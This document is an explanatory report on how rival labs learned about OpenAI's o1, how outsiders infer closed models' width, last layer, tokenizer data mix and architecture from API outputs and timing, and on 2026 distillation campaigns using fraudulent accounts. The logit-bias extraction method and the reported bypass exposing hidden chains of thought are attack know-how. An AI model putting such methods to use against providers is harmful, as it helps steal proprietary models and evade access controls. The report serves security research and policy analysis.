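But only part of the gain came from training. Reasoning models also write far more before they answer, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as much with extended reasoning switched on. Epoch AI attributes about half of the Claude gain to the extra text, so a tenfold gain would be roughly threefold from training and threefold from writing more. The tests are also weighted toward tasks with checkable answers, which suit the method best, and creative writing barely improved.

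### What OpenAI believed about its rivals

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has offered a possible explanation of why OpenAI did not keep such a valuable technique secret for longer. A source he considered credible told him that OpenAI had held the improvements back for a while, and that its employees believed other top AI companies had already worked out something similar. According to the source, those companies were in fact well behind, and releasing o1 helped them much more than OpenAI had expected.

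Greenblatt concluded that secrecy had worked surprisingly well until the release, despite the press reports and presumably many rumours. He also concluded that people at AI companies may be bad at judging their competitors' progress, and may think they are in a close race when they aren't. He thought there had been another case like this at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

A reader asked what rivals could have learned from o1 when its method was secret. Greenblatt replied that the release revealed some useful information, and he thought most of it came from people using the model rather than from the blog post. He said the release also gave rivals a reason to try the idea, because they had not known how important it was or how good the results were.

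All this is hearsay from one unnamed source, but the dates mostly fit. None of the five rivals released a reasoning model in the ten months after the first Q* report, and all of them did in the next six. Google released its model 14 weeks after o1 and Anthropic 24 weeks after, which is plausible for companies that began serious work in September. Anthropic's models were already writing some hidden notes before they answered, as *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* points out, but o1 took the idea much further.

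DeepSeek fits the claim from Greenblatt's source less well. It had a preview ready within ten weeks of o1's release, and Epoch AI takes three months as the typical length of a new training run. Reinforcement learning on an existing model can be faster, but DeepSeek also needed the software, the questions and time for failed experiments, so it had probably started before OpenAI released o1. The source may still be right, because OpenAI's staff may not have counted DeepSeek among their top competitors.

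A lab can easily make the mistake of assuming that its rivals already have its technique, because its researchers know how simple the idea is and can't see that a rival hasn't tried it. They will then see little point in withholding the technique for safety. OpenAI might have released o1 anyway, because it had a product to sell, but according to Greenblatt it gave up a longer lead than it knew it had.

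### How much the announcement gave away

Jesse Hoogland, who leads the AI safety research group Timaeus, argued in *o1 a technical primer* that outsiders could infer a lot about o1 from the little OpenAI had said, because the company had "leaked enough bits [of information] to tightly constrain the space of possibilities".

His argument, which built on a talk by the computer scientists Sasha Rush and Daniel Ritter, was a process of elimination. OpenAI's announcement established that it had used reinforcement learning, that the learning acted on the chain of thought and that it needed relatively little data. Hoogland took this to mean that the model made attempts at a problem and that a verifier, a program or another model, judged them. He saw four ways for OpenAI to use the verdicts:

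- Keep the successful attempts and train on them.
- Score the steps within each attempt and reward good ones.
- Use the scores to guide a search through possible next steps.
- Combine several attempts into one, for example by adding a correction to a wrong attempt.

Hoogland thought the last of these was unlikely because of a remark by OpenAI's Noam Brown. Brown said the team had been planning how to get the model to correct itself and change its approach, but the model had started doing both on its own. Hoogland concluded that there were few ingredients and few ways to combine them, so open developers would catch up.

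Rivals found a working method within weeks, but the favourite guess about OpenAI's method turned out to be a poor guide. Rush thought OpenAI most likely rewarded individual steps. DeepSeek tried that and gave it up, and instead rewarded R1-Zero for its final answer and format. A reader commenting on Hoogland's article had suggested something similar, with software tests as an example of a verifier. OpenAI's announcement had therefore narrowed the problem to a handful of candidates, but labs still had to use computing power to find out which one worked. Like DeepSeek, Moonshot did without tree search, and it published its paper only hours after DeepSeek, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*. The similarity of the two companies' methods suggests that there were few good options. OpenAI has not confirmed how it trained o1, so R1 shows one way to get similar results, not necessarily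 OpenAI's.

Greenblatt and Hoogland agree that a little information was enough, but disagree about where it came from. A rival could test o1 on unpublished problems and see that the scores were not just marketing. The API also reported the number of hidden tokens billed, so a rival could see how much more the model wrote on harder problems. But rivals learned about the use of reinforcement learning from the blog post, which also contained the two graphs and the complete chains of thought. The post was probably more useful for showing rivals what to try, and the product for persuading them that it was worth the money.

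When reinforcement learning did nothing for DeepSeek's smaller models, the company had to decide whether to try again with much larger ones. The release of o1 showed that some version of the idea worked. Without that evidence, a company might reasonably have stopped.

### Other explanations

Public research helped rivals. DeepSeek had published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1. By then academics had been training models on their own successful chains of thought for two years, and OpenAI had published work on rewarding individual steps. According to the supplement, though, few researchers had used reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. All these papers were public before September 2024, so they better explain why rivals could move fast than why so many products appeared just after o1.

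It is also possible that some rivals would have had reasoning models in 2025 even if OpenAI had released nothing. DeepSeek found that its method needed a strong starting model, and several labs had models of that quality by late 2024. DeepSeek also trained an Alibaba mathematics model from August 2024 in the same way as R1-Zero. The resulting model scored 22% on AIME, compared with 8% for Alibaba's own finished version. A sentence in the supplement could mean that DeepSeek did this "prior to the launch" of o1, which would make it independent rediscovery, or only that Alibaba had released the starting model by then.

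Rumour alone probably did little, since no rival had a comparable product before September 2024. But it may have led some labs to begin small projects that they expanded after o1's release.

There is little sign that job moves were decisive. The first two companies in the table were Chinese, whereas nearby American labs would be expected to come first if departing OpenAI employees had been the main route. Epoch AI also notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Former OpenAI employees could still have helped Google or Anthropic.

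The most contentious explanation is that DeepSeek trained on o1's outputs. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had proof of this, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*, and Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had made the same accusation without giving details. DeepSeek's researchers denied it, telling the referees of the *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. In the supplement, they say they pre-trained the underlying model only on web pages and e-books and did not deliberately include text from OpenAI's models. But they acknowledge that some of the web pages contained many answers from those models, and that their model may have learned from these indirectly.

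Outsiders can't fully check DeepSeek's denial without the data. Sun called it as convincing as one could expect in a publication. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who refereed the paper, could not be completely sure, but he thought other labs' replications had shown that the recipe was good enough without OpenAI's outputs. DeepSeek's test on the August model supports his view, since that model predates o1 and can't have learned from o1's answers. These results show that DeepSeek did not need o1's outputs, but they don't show that it never used them.

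Hiding o1's chains of thought probably kept rivals from copying it faster. Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter model scored 73% on AIME after DeepSeek trained it on R1's full chains and answers, compared with 47% from reinforcement learning alone. A rival with a large supply of o1's chains could have used them the same way. Some outside researchers got long worked solutions by asking o1 for them, so OpenAI had only partly prevented this kind of copying.

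### Who could have stopped it

Until September 2024, OpenAI controlled most of what its rivals knew about o1. It could have published the scores without the graphs and sample chains of thought, and its rivals might then have needed some extra weeks of experiments. It could also have used o1 only inside the company. Customers then couldn't have confirmed that the model was as good as rumoured, but OpenAI would have lost the sales.

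After releasing o1, OpenAI could still limit how much of the model's reasoning customers saw, but it could not stop DeepSeek from publishing its own method. From January 2025, labs that wanted to build a reasoning model could read DeepSeek's paper and no longer had to infer anything from o1.

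## Estimating a model's design from its API

Customers could see that o1 took longer to answer and did better at mathematics. Outsiders who measure a closed model more carefully can also learn something about how it was built, such as its size or the mix of text it was trained on. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that a customer could copy the entire last layer of two of OpenAI's smaller models for less than $20. Most of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, a competitor, but one of them worked at OpenAI, which had given permission.

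### How scores reveal a model's width

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. The earlier layers reduce the prompt to a list of numbers, the hidden vector h. The last layer multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix W to get the scores z:

z = W × h

The number of entries in h is the model's width, or hidden dimension. Large models typically have a width of several thousand and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens or more.

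Suppose a model knows only four words and has a width of two:

| Word | Row of W | Prompt 1, h = (1, 2) | Prompt 2, h = (3, 1) | Prompt 3, h = (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| dog | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| runs | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| sleeps | 2, −1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The score for "sleeps" after the first prompt, for example, is 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0.

An outsider sees only the scores. The scores for prompt 2 are not a multiple of those for prompt 1, so the width must be at least two. The scores for prompt 3 equal twice those for prompt 1 plus those for prompt 2. Every later set of scores is also a combination of the first two, because the last layer receives only two numbers. If the width were three, the third set would almost certainly not have been such a combination. The outsider can therefore estimate the width by sending prompts until a new set of scores is a combination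 of the earlier sets, then counting those earlier sets.

The scores also reveal most of W, but not all of it. If OpenAI doubled every number in W and halved every hidden vector, customers would get the same scores.

Real scores contain rounding errors, so later sets never match a combination of earlier ones exactly. Carlini and colleagues instead calculated the singular values of the collected scores and looked for a sudden drop. Their estimate of the width was within one of the true value for five of the six open models they tested. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but measured 757 because the trained model was in effect using only 757 dimensions.

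### What the team recovered

Commercial APIs did not show the raw scores. OpenAI's API gave the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also had a setting called logit bias, which made chosen tokens more or less likely. Customers could combine the two to work out the scores of tokens outside the top five.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying the last layer |
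|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the team not to publish the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models. It had retired the other three models. The team deleted the data afterwards.

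Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently found the same weakness at about the same time, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). They measured a version of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $1,000. The singular values of its outputs dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs would have pushed the measurement up. The guess could be wrong, since developers sometimes choose other widths, such as 1,536 for babbage-002.

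Even an exact width does not give the size of the model. The rule of 12 × width² parameters per layer gives about 200 million for a width of 4,096, but the outsider still doesn't know the number of layers. Finlayson and colleagues noted that most known models of this width have about 7 billion parameters, but that a mixture of experts could have many more.

The last layer is also a small part of a large model. GPT-3 has a width of 12,288 and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so its last layer has about 0.6 billion of its 175 billion parameters.

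### How Google and OpenAI responded

Carlini's team had the idea in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial APIs. They told the providers in December and waited 90 days, according to their blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). Google then changed its API, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, shortly before the paper came out.

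Both companies limited requests that used logit bias and log-probabilities together. This made the attack about ten times as expensive but did not prevent it, because a customer could still infer scores from logit bias alone. Removing logit bias would have been safer, but some customers relied on it to control what the model wrote. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

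Finlayson and colleagues thought providers might do better to leave this access open, because customers could use the last layer as a signature to check whether a provider had changed a model without telling them.

By October 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still gave access to log-probabilities, and only for a few models, according to *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025). The mathematics behind the attack still works on any model of this design that exposes its scores, but most leading models no longer expose them.

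A more precise version was never practical for large models. Most models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length before the last layer, and in principle an outsider can use this to work out W up to a rotation. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that the queries would cost over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and over $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model at GPT-4 Turbo's prices. For a model that large, the calculation after the queries would take thousands of years on the hardware they used.

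### Why the method stops at the last layer

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers before the last one. The last layer only multiplies and adds, but earlier layers also apply non-linear functions, so the counting argument does not work for them.

*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) showed with small test networks that some of the missing information is not in the outputs. Suppose a developer adds two identical units to a layer, and the next step adds the output of one and subtracts the output of the other. The network has more weights, but no query can reveal them because the units' outputs always cancel. In one matrix of Khilar's network, 1,792 of the 2,048 degrees of freedom had no effect on the output.

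A rival would not need a model's exact weights if it could find different weights that produced the same behavior. This would give it the model's capability but not the training method, and it could get much of that capability much more easily by training on the model's answers.

### Training data from a tokenizer

A tokenizer splits text into tokens for a model. Even closed labs often publish their tokenizers so that customers can estimate the cost of a query. In *Data Mixture Inference*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) used these tokenizers to work out what kinds of text the labs had trained them on.

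A standard tokenizer starts with single bytes, which in English are single characters. To train it, software merges the most common pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. The tokenizer stores the merges in order, so anyone who has it can see which pair was most common at each step.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "t" followed by "h" occurs 30 times per 1,000 characters in English and 5 times in computer code. A semicolon followed by a new line never occurs in English and occurs 20 times in code. If English makes up a share a of the text and the tokenizer merged "th" first, then

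30a + 5(1 − a) ≥ 20(1 − a)

so English makes up at least a third of the text. Every merge gives many such limits, and Hayase and colleagues used software to find the mixture that came closest to satisfying all of them. On tokenizers they had trained themselves on known mixtures, the average squared error was at least 100 times smaller than for random guesses.

Researchers estimated that 63% of the text used to train GPT-3.5's tokenizer was code and only 3% was in languages other than English. They put the non-English share at 39% for GPT-4o's tokenizer, and the code share at 58% for the tokenizer that Anthropic apparently used for its first two generations of Claude.

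Meta built Llama 3's tokenizer by taking GPT-3.5's list of 100,000 merges and adding 27,744 more. OpenAI's published tokenizer therefore gave Meta a working component as well as information.

The estimates describe the tokenizer's training text, which can differ from the model's. Hayase and colleagues estimated that books made up 23% of the text used to train the original Llama tokenizer, while Meta had reported 4.5% for the model's training text. The method also gives only the shares of broad categories, so it can't show which code a lab chose or how it filtered web pages, choices that take many experiments to get right.

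### Architecture from response times

Providers often save a model's computation on a prompt so that responses to later prompts with the same beginning can start sooner. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, used this difference in timing to learn about the architecture of an OpenAI model.

In a decoder-only transformer, the design behind nearly all chatbots, each token can use information only from earlier tokens, so work saved from the beginning of one prompt can be reused for another that starts the same way. In an encoder, every token uses information from every other token, so changing the end of a prompt changes the calculation for all of it. If a model responds faster to a prompt that repeats an earlier beginning but has a new ending, this suggests that it is a decoder.

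Gu and colleagues tested 17 providers in September and October 2024, with 250 timings of each kind per test, and detected saved prompts at eight. One of the models tested was OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which turns a text into a list of numbers for use in search. Developers build such models as either encoders or decoders, and OpenAI had not said which it had chosen. The timings showed that the model was a decoder, assuming it was a transformer. The numbers changed when the ending of the text changed, so OpenAI was not simply returning a stored answer.

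This discovery was modest because it only distinguished between two well-known designs. The privacy problem was more serious. Seven providers shared saved prompts between customers, so one customer could in principle check whether another had recently sent a particular text. At least five providers made changes after the researchers contacted them.

### How GPT-4o makes pictures

When OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o in 2025, outsiders tried to infer the method from the images. An autoregressive model builds an image piece by piece, much as a language model writes text, while a diffusion model starts with random noise and gradually removes it.

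Yan, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-ImgEval*, made 10,000 pictures with a diffusion-based generator and another 10,000 with an autoregressive one that works from coarse to fine detail. They trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart, and it consistently labelled GPT-4o's pictures as diffusion-made. They concluded that GPT-4o first plans the picture with an autoregressive model and then draws it with a diffusion model. OpenAI had also published a sample picture that showed this sequence.

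*VTBench* (2025) concluded instead that GPT-4o was autoregressive throughout. When asked to copy unreadable text exactly, GPT-4o tended to turn it into real words, which suggested that a language model was shaping the picture.

Neither argument is conclusive. The classifier was trained on only two kinds of generator, so it would have assigned the images to one of them even if OpenAI had used a third. A language model would also influence the picture in the combined design, so the corrected text fits both theories.

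*BLIP3-o* (2025), a family of open models, uses the combined design partly because of unconfirmed theories about GPT-4o. Its developers still had to work out by experiment how to represent a picture between the two stages and how to train the first stage to produce that representation. Yan and colleagues could not settle such details either, and listed four possible designs.

### Size from knowledge, speed and price

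Some methods that still work in 2026 need only ordinary access to a model. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimates a model's size from how many questions about obscure facts it answers correctly. A small model can reason well, but it can't deduce the year a little-known museum opened. To answer that question, it needs to have the date stored in its weights. Li used 93 open-weight models of known size to measure how scores on about 1,300 questions rise with the number of parameters.

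The estimates are rough, with a 90% range of about a factor of three either way. If the method gives one trillion parameters, the true number could easily be 350 billion or 3 trillion. A cautious model may also refuse questions it could answer, which makes it look smaller.

Outsiders can also estimate a model's size from its speed and price. To write each token, the chips have to read all the active weights from memory. A model with 400 billion active weights of one byte each has to read 24 terabytes a second to write 60 tokens a second. But outsiders don't know how many chips share this work, or whether the provider uses speculative decoding to get several tokens from one reading. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* uses such evidence to give a rough estimate of 400 billion parameters for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and calls its figures for closed models "rather uncertain".

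Prices are hard to interpret because they depend on business decisions as well as a model's design. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI doubles its price for cached input in long conversations with its GPT-5.6 models, while Anthropic's price per token stays the same. Their models may handle long texts differently, or the companies may just have different pricing policies.

### What providers can hide

None of these methods recovered a training recipe. A rival that knew GPT-3.5's exact width and the share of code in its tokenizer's data would still not know how OpenAI selected the training text, which rewards it used or which experiments failed. The GPT-3 paper disclosed far more about that model's dimensions than these measurements could, and even its full list of settings probably did little to reduce copiers' computing costs.

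Providers can remove some of the signals at little cost:

| Signal | What outsiders can infer | How a provider can hide it | Cost to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output scores | Width and last layer | Restrict log-probabilities and logit bias | Less control over the output |
| Tokenizer | Rough mix of training text | Keep it private, as Anthropic did with Claude 3 | Harder to predict the cost of a query |
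| Response times for repeated prompts | Type of architecture | Delay the faster answers | Slower service |
| Factual knowledge | Approximate size | Make the model refuse more questions | A less useful model |
| General speed and price | Approximate size | Serve the model more slowly or change the price | A worse product |
| Text and pictures | Hints about the design | Stop offering the feature | No feature |

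The first two signals are the least disruptive to hide, because most customers never use them. Delaying answers to repeated prompts is more disruptive, though the provider still saves computing power. The last three signals are unavoidable with paying customers, who need to see the model's answers, can time them, and know what they paid.

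## The distillation campaigns reported in 2026

A company that can't see inside a rival's closed model can still pay for the model's answers and train its own model on them, which is called distillation. During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on a very large scale, mostly through false accounts and resellers.

### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

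Google researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean introduced "knowledge distillation" in 2015 for image and speech recognition. They wanted a small model, the student, to do nearly as well as a large one, the teacher, while costing less to run.

Applied to a language model, the method uses the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. The training software adjusts the student to reduce

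Loss = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i, qᵢ is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three words and the text so far is "Take the tablets with":

| Next word | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Push if the student sees the probabilities | Push if the student sees only "food" |
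|---|---|---|---|---|
| food | 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| water | 0.3 | 0.2 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| milk | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.4 |

The loss is 1.12, and it would fall to 0.90 if the student matched the teacher. The software raises or lowers the student's score for each word in proportion to the gap between the two probabilities, which gives the fourth column. The student learns from a single example that "food" is the best choice, "water" is also reasonable and "milk" is not.

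Hinton's team also divided both models' scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's probabilities become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, so the student learns more from the less likely words.

### Learning from a teacher's text

Customers of a commercial API rarely see these probabilities. Nathan Lambert points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that they therefore can't use the original method. They see only the word the teacher chose. If it chose "food", the software treats "food" as the right answer and everything else as wrong, as in the last column of the table. It even lowers the student's probability for "water", although the teacher gave "water" a higher probability than the student did.

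If the teacher completed the sentence a thousand times, it would write "food" about 600 times, "water" 300 times and "milk" 100 times. The average push would be the same as in the fourth column. Text can therefore teach the student the same thing, but it takes many more examples.

"Distillation" now usually means this second method. A developer collects prompts, gets a stronger model to answer them, discards the bad answers and trains its own model to predict the rest, token by token. The developer's model also picks up the stronger model's habits. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, offers this as the reason some Chinese models say they are Claude.

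Distillation does not give the student's developer the teacher's training method. The smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 only learned to copy R1's written answers. Someone who had collected those answers without reading DeepSeek's paper would have useful training examples, but would not know what DeepSeek had rewarded or which experiments had failed. As Toner told the Senate, a developer can't steal a model wholesale through distillation, but can use it to speed up or skip some phases of its own work.

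Rivals can also use a teacher model for more than example answers. Anthropic reported that Chinese labs had asked Claude to grade answers, to provide rewards for reinforcement learning, and to invent tasks for a model to train on. The labs still needed their own reinforcement learning system to use the grades and tasks.

Distillation is an ordinary practice when a company owns both models. Google, for example, distils its cheaper Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. The dispute is about competitors who distil another company's models without permission.

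### Anthropic's report of February 2026

The three leading American companies published complaints in February. Google reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Defense One (2026) reported that OpenAI told a House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distil OpenAI's models by "new, obfuscated methods".

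Anthropic gave the most detail. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, the company said that three labs had exchanged over 16 million messages and replies with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Lab | Exchanges | What it sought | How Anthropic linked the accounts to the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass censorship | Data attached to the requests, traced to specific researchers |
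| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step tasks with software tools, programming, computer use, vision | Data attached to the requests, matching senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and coordinating tools | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for about 1% of the total, and MiniMax for nearly 80%.

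Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. The labs got around this by buying access from proxy services, which resell American models through large numbers of accounts. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers.

Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours. A rival can start copying a model's new capabilities almost as soon as the model is released, though the rival still has to train its own model on the answers.

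Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic published its conclusions but not the records behind them. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because it supports export controls on advanced chips. It argued in the same post that distillation makes those controls look less effective than they are, since people mistake copied capabilities for Chinese innovation. Still, it described different evidence for each lab and said other firms had seen the same actors on their own platforms. None of the three labs had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

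In June, Anthropic told two senators that Alibaba had run an even larger campaign, with 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models* (2026). The campaign lasted from 22 April to 5 June, as Uren noted in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026). Each account therefore averaged about 26 exchanges a day, no more than a busy programmer might have.

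### The White House memo and the September advisory

In a memo on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). The memo named no companies. Kratsios also wrote that the resulting models lacked the full capabilities of the American ones but sold for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. The next day, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

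In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot by name, alleging that it had distilled Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, to develop Kimi K3, as Chow reported in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026). Several AI researchers objected that there was no evidence for this, as Shen reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (2026).

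In September, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), that named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The agencies alleged that the companies had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of the companies' strategy.

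The advisory lists the American models that each company allegedly used and sometimes the Chinese model that benefited. Moonshot allegedly used GPT-4o for Kimi K2 and Fable 5 for K3, and MiniMax allegedly used several Claude and Gemini models for M2. But the agencies published no samples of the traffic, and they included some activities that other people would not call theft. They noted that MiniMax's programmers had used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, for its intended purpose of writing and reviewing software, although MiniMax was not supposed to have access. Their list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models.

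### Dates that do not fit

The advisory's account of DeepSeek has a more serious problem. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek had distilled 12 American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. At least eight of the 12 models came out after that:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025
- Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and Gemini 2.5 Flash in April
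- Claude Sonnet 4 in May
- Grok 4 in July
- Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 in August
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September

The last three came out after the period the agencies gave. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were certainly available in time. The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", do not exactly match the name of any OpenAI product.

The most likely explanation is that the agencies combined several versions of DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek released an updated R1 in May 2025 and V3.1 and V3.2 later that year, and it could have used the newer American models for those. If so, most of the list is irrelevant to the original R1, which caused alarm in January 2025. Yet the agencies used their account to dispute the $5.6 million DeepSeek gave as the cost of training the first V3. They may be right that this figure leaves out the cost of distilled data, but eight of their 12 examples can't have contributed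 to that cost.

The list also omits o1, the model whose hidden reasoning DeepSeek supposedly copied. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, Microsoft's security researchers saw people thought to have links to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024. That would fit the timing, but it doesn't show what DeepSeek did with the data, and DeepSeek has denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs.

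### OpenAI's report of 30 September

OpenAI described a much smaller and more specialised campaign in its post "Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign". The operators wanted the chains of thought that OpenAI hides from customers, and they found a way to make its models reproduce them.

According to *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI first saw a little of this activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, it counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users. The number of users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI said it had fully stopped the operation, four weeks after the first signs. At its height, the campaign used only about four prompts per user, so no single account would have stood out.

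OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot and said it was unsure whether the rest was related. It gave no evidence for the attribution and told Johnson it was withholding further information for security reasons. OpenAI banned the accounts and fixed the flaw, but said other companies' models had the same weakness. Outside researchers reported a similar problem to OpenAI in August, so at least two groups found it within a couple of months.

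### How China and the companies replied

China's Ministry of Commerce called the American accusations groundless on 9 September. A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, including American ones, and accused the United States of trying to keep a monopoly on computing power and data, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

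The spokesperson added that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, but named none. Even if this is true, the cases differ, because DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly lets others train on its outputs, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms forbid competitors from training on theirs. The ministry didn't address the false accounts.

Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, answered the claim about Kimi K3 on social media. Xia wrote that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that developing a leading model in 15 days would be a Guinness world record (Wallstreetcn, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). But Anthropic seems to have been restoring access to Fable on 1 July, not releasing it for the first time. The US government had used export controls to make the company withdraw the model in June, so Moonshot may have had somewhat longer than 15 days.

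Xia's main point is still reasonable. Moonshot must have begun pre-training a model as large as K3 long before July, so answers from Fable could only have influenced the last stages of training. Given the timing, Lambert thought Fable had probably had no effect on K3, though it might help Moonshot's later models.

### How much distillation helps

Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation has helped them. The three agencies called it the "critical core" of Chinese model development, which they inferred from the size and sophistication of the campaigns. But a large campaign shows that a lab thinks the data is worth having, not how much the data improved its model. Toner, who testified five months earlier, found strong evidence that the companies were distilling but thought other factors were at least as important. She mentioned the skill of Chinese researchers, as well as hacking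 and insiders.

Experiments on open models give a rough idea of what is possible. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on answers from R1, and Epoch AI compares the results:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
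| Qwen, 32 billion | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 14-billion-parameter student is nearly as good as its teacher at mathematics, but the smallest student loses most of the teacher's ability on the hardest problems. Epoch AI estimates that reaching the same scores without distillation would take several times as much pre-training compute for GPQA and hundreds of times or more for MATH. Epoch AI distrusts so large a difference between the two tests, because a student can do very well on the kind of question it was trained on and much worse on others.

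Two broader comparisons suggest a more modest gain. Olmo 3, an open American model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as many tokens. Epoch AI treats the factor of six as an upper limit because other improvements also contributed. OpenAI's small models are probably distilled from its large ones and may have several times fewer parameters, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time. However, the mini models do much worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge.

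Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can make a lab's computing power go several times as far. A threefold gain would be worth about a year of progress on RAND's trend. That would not cancel out the advantage of the leading American companies. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

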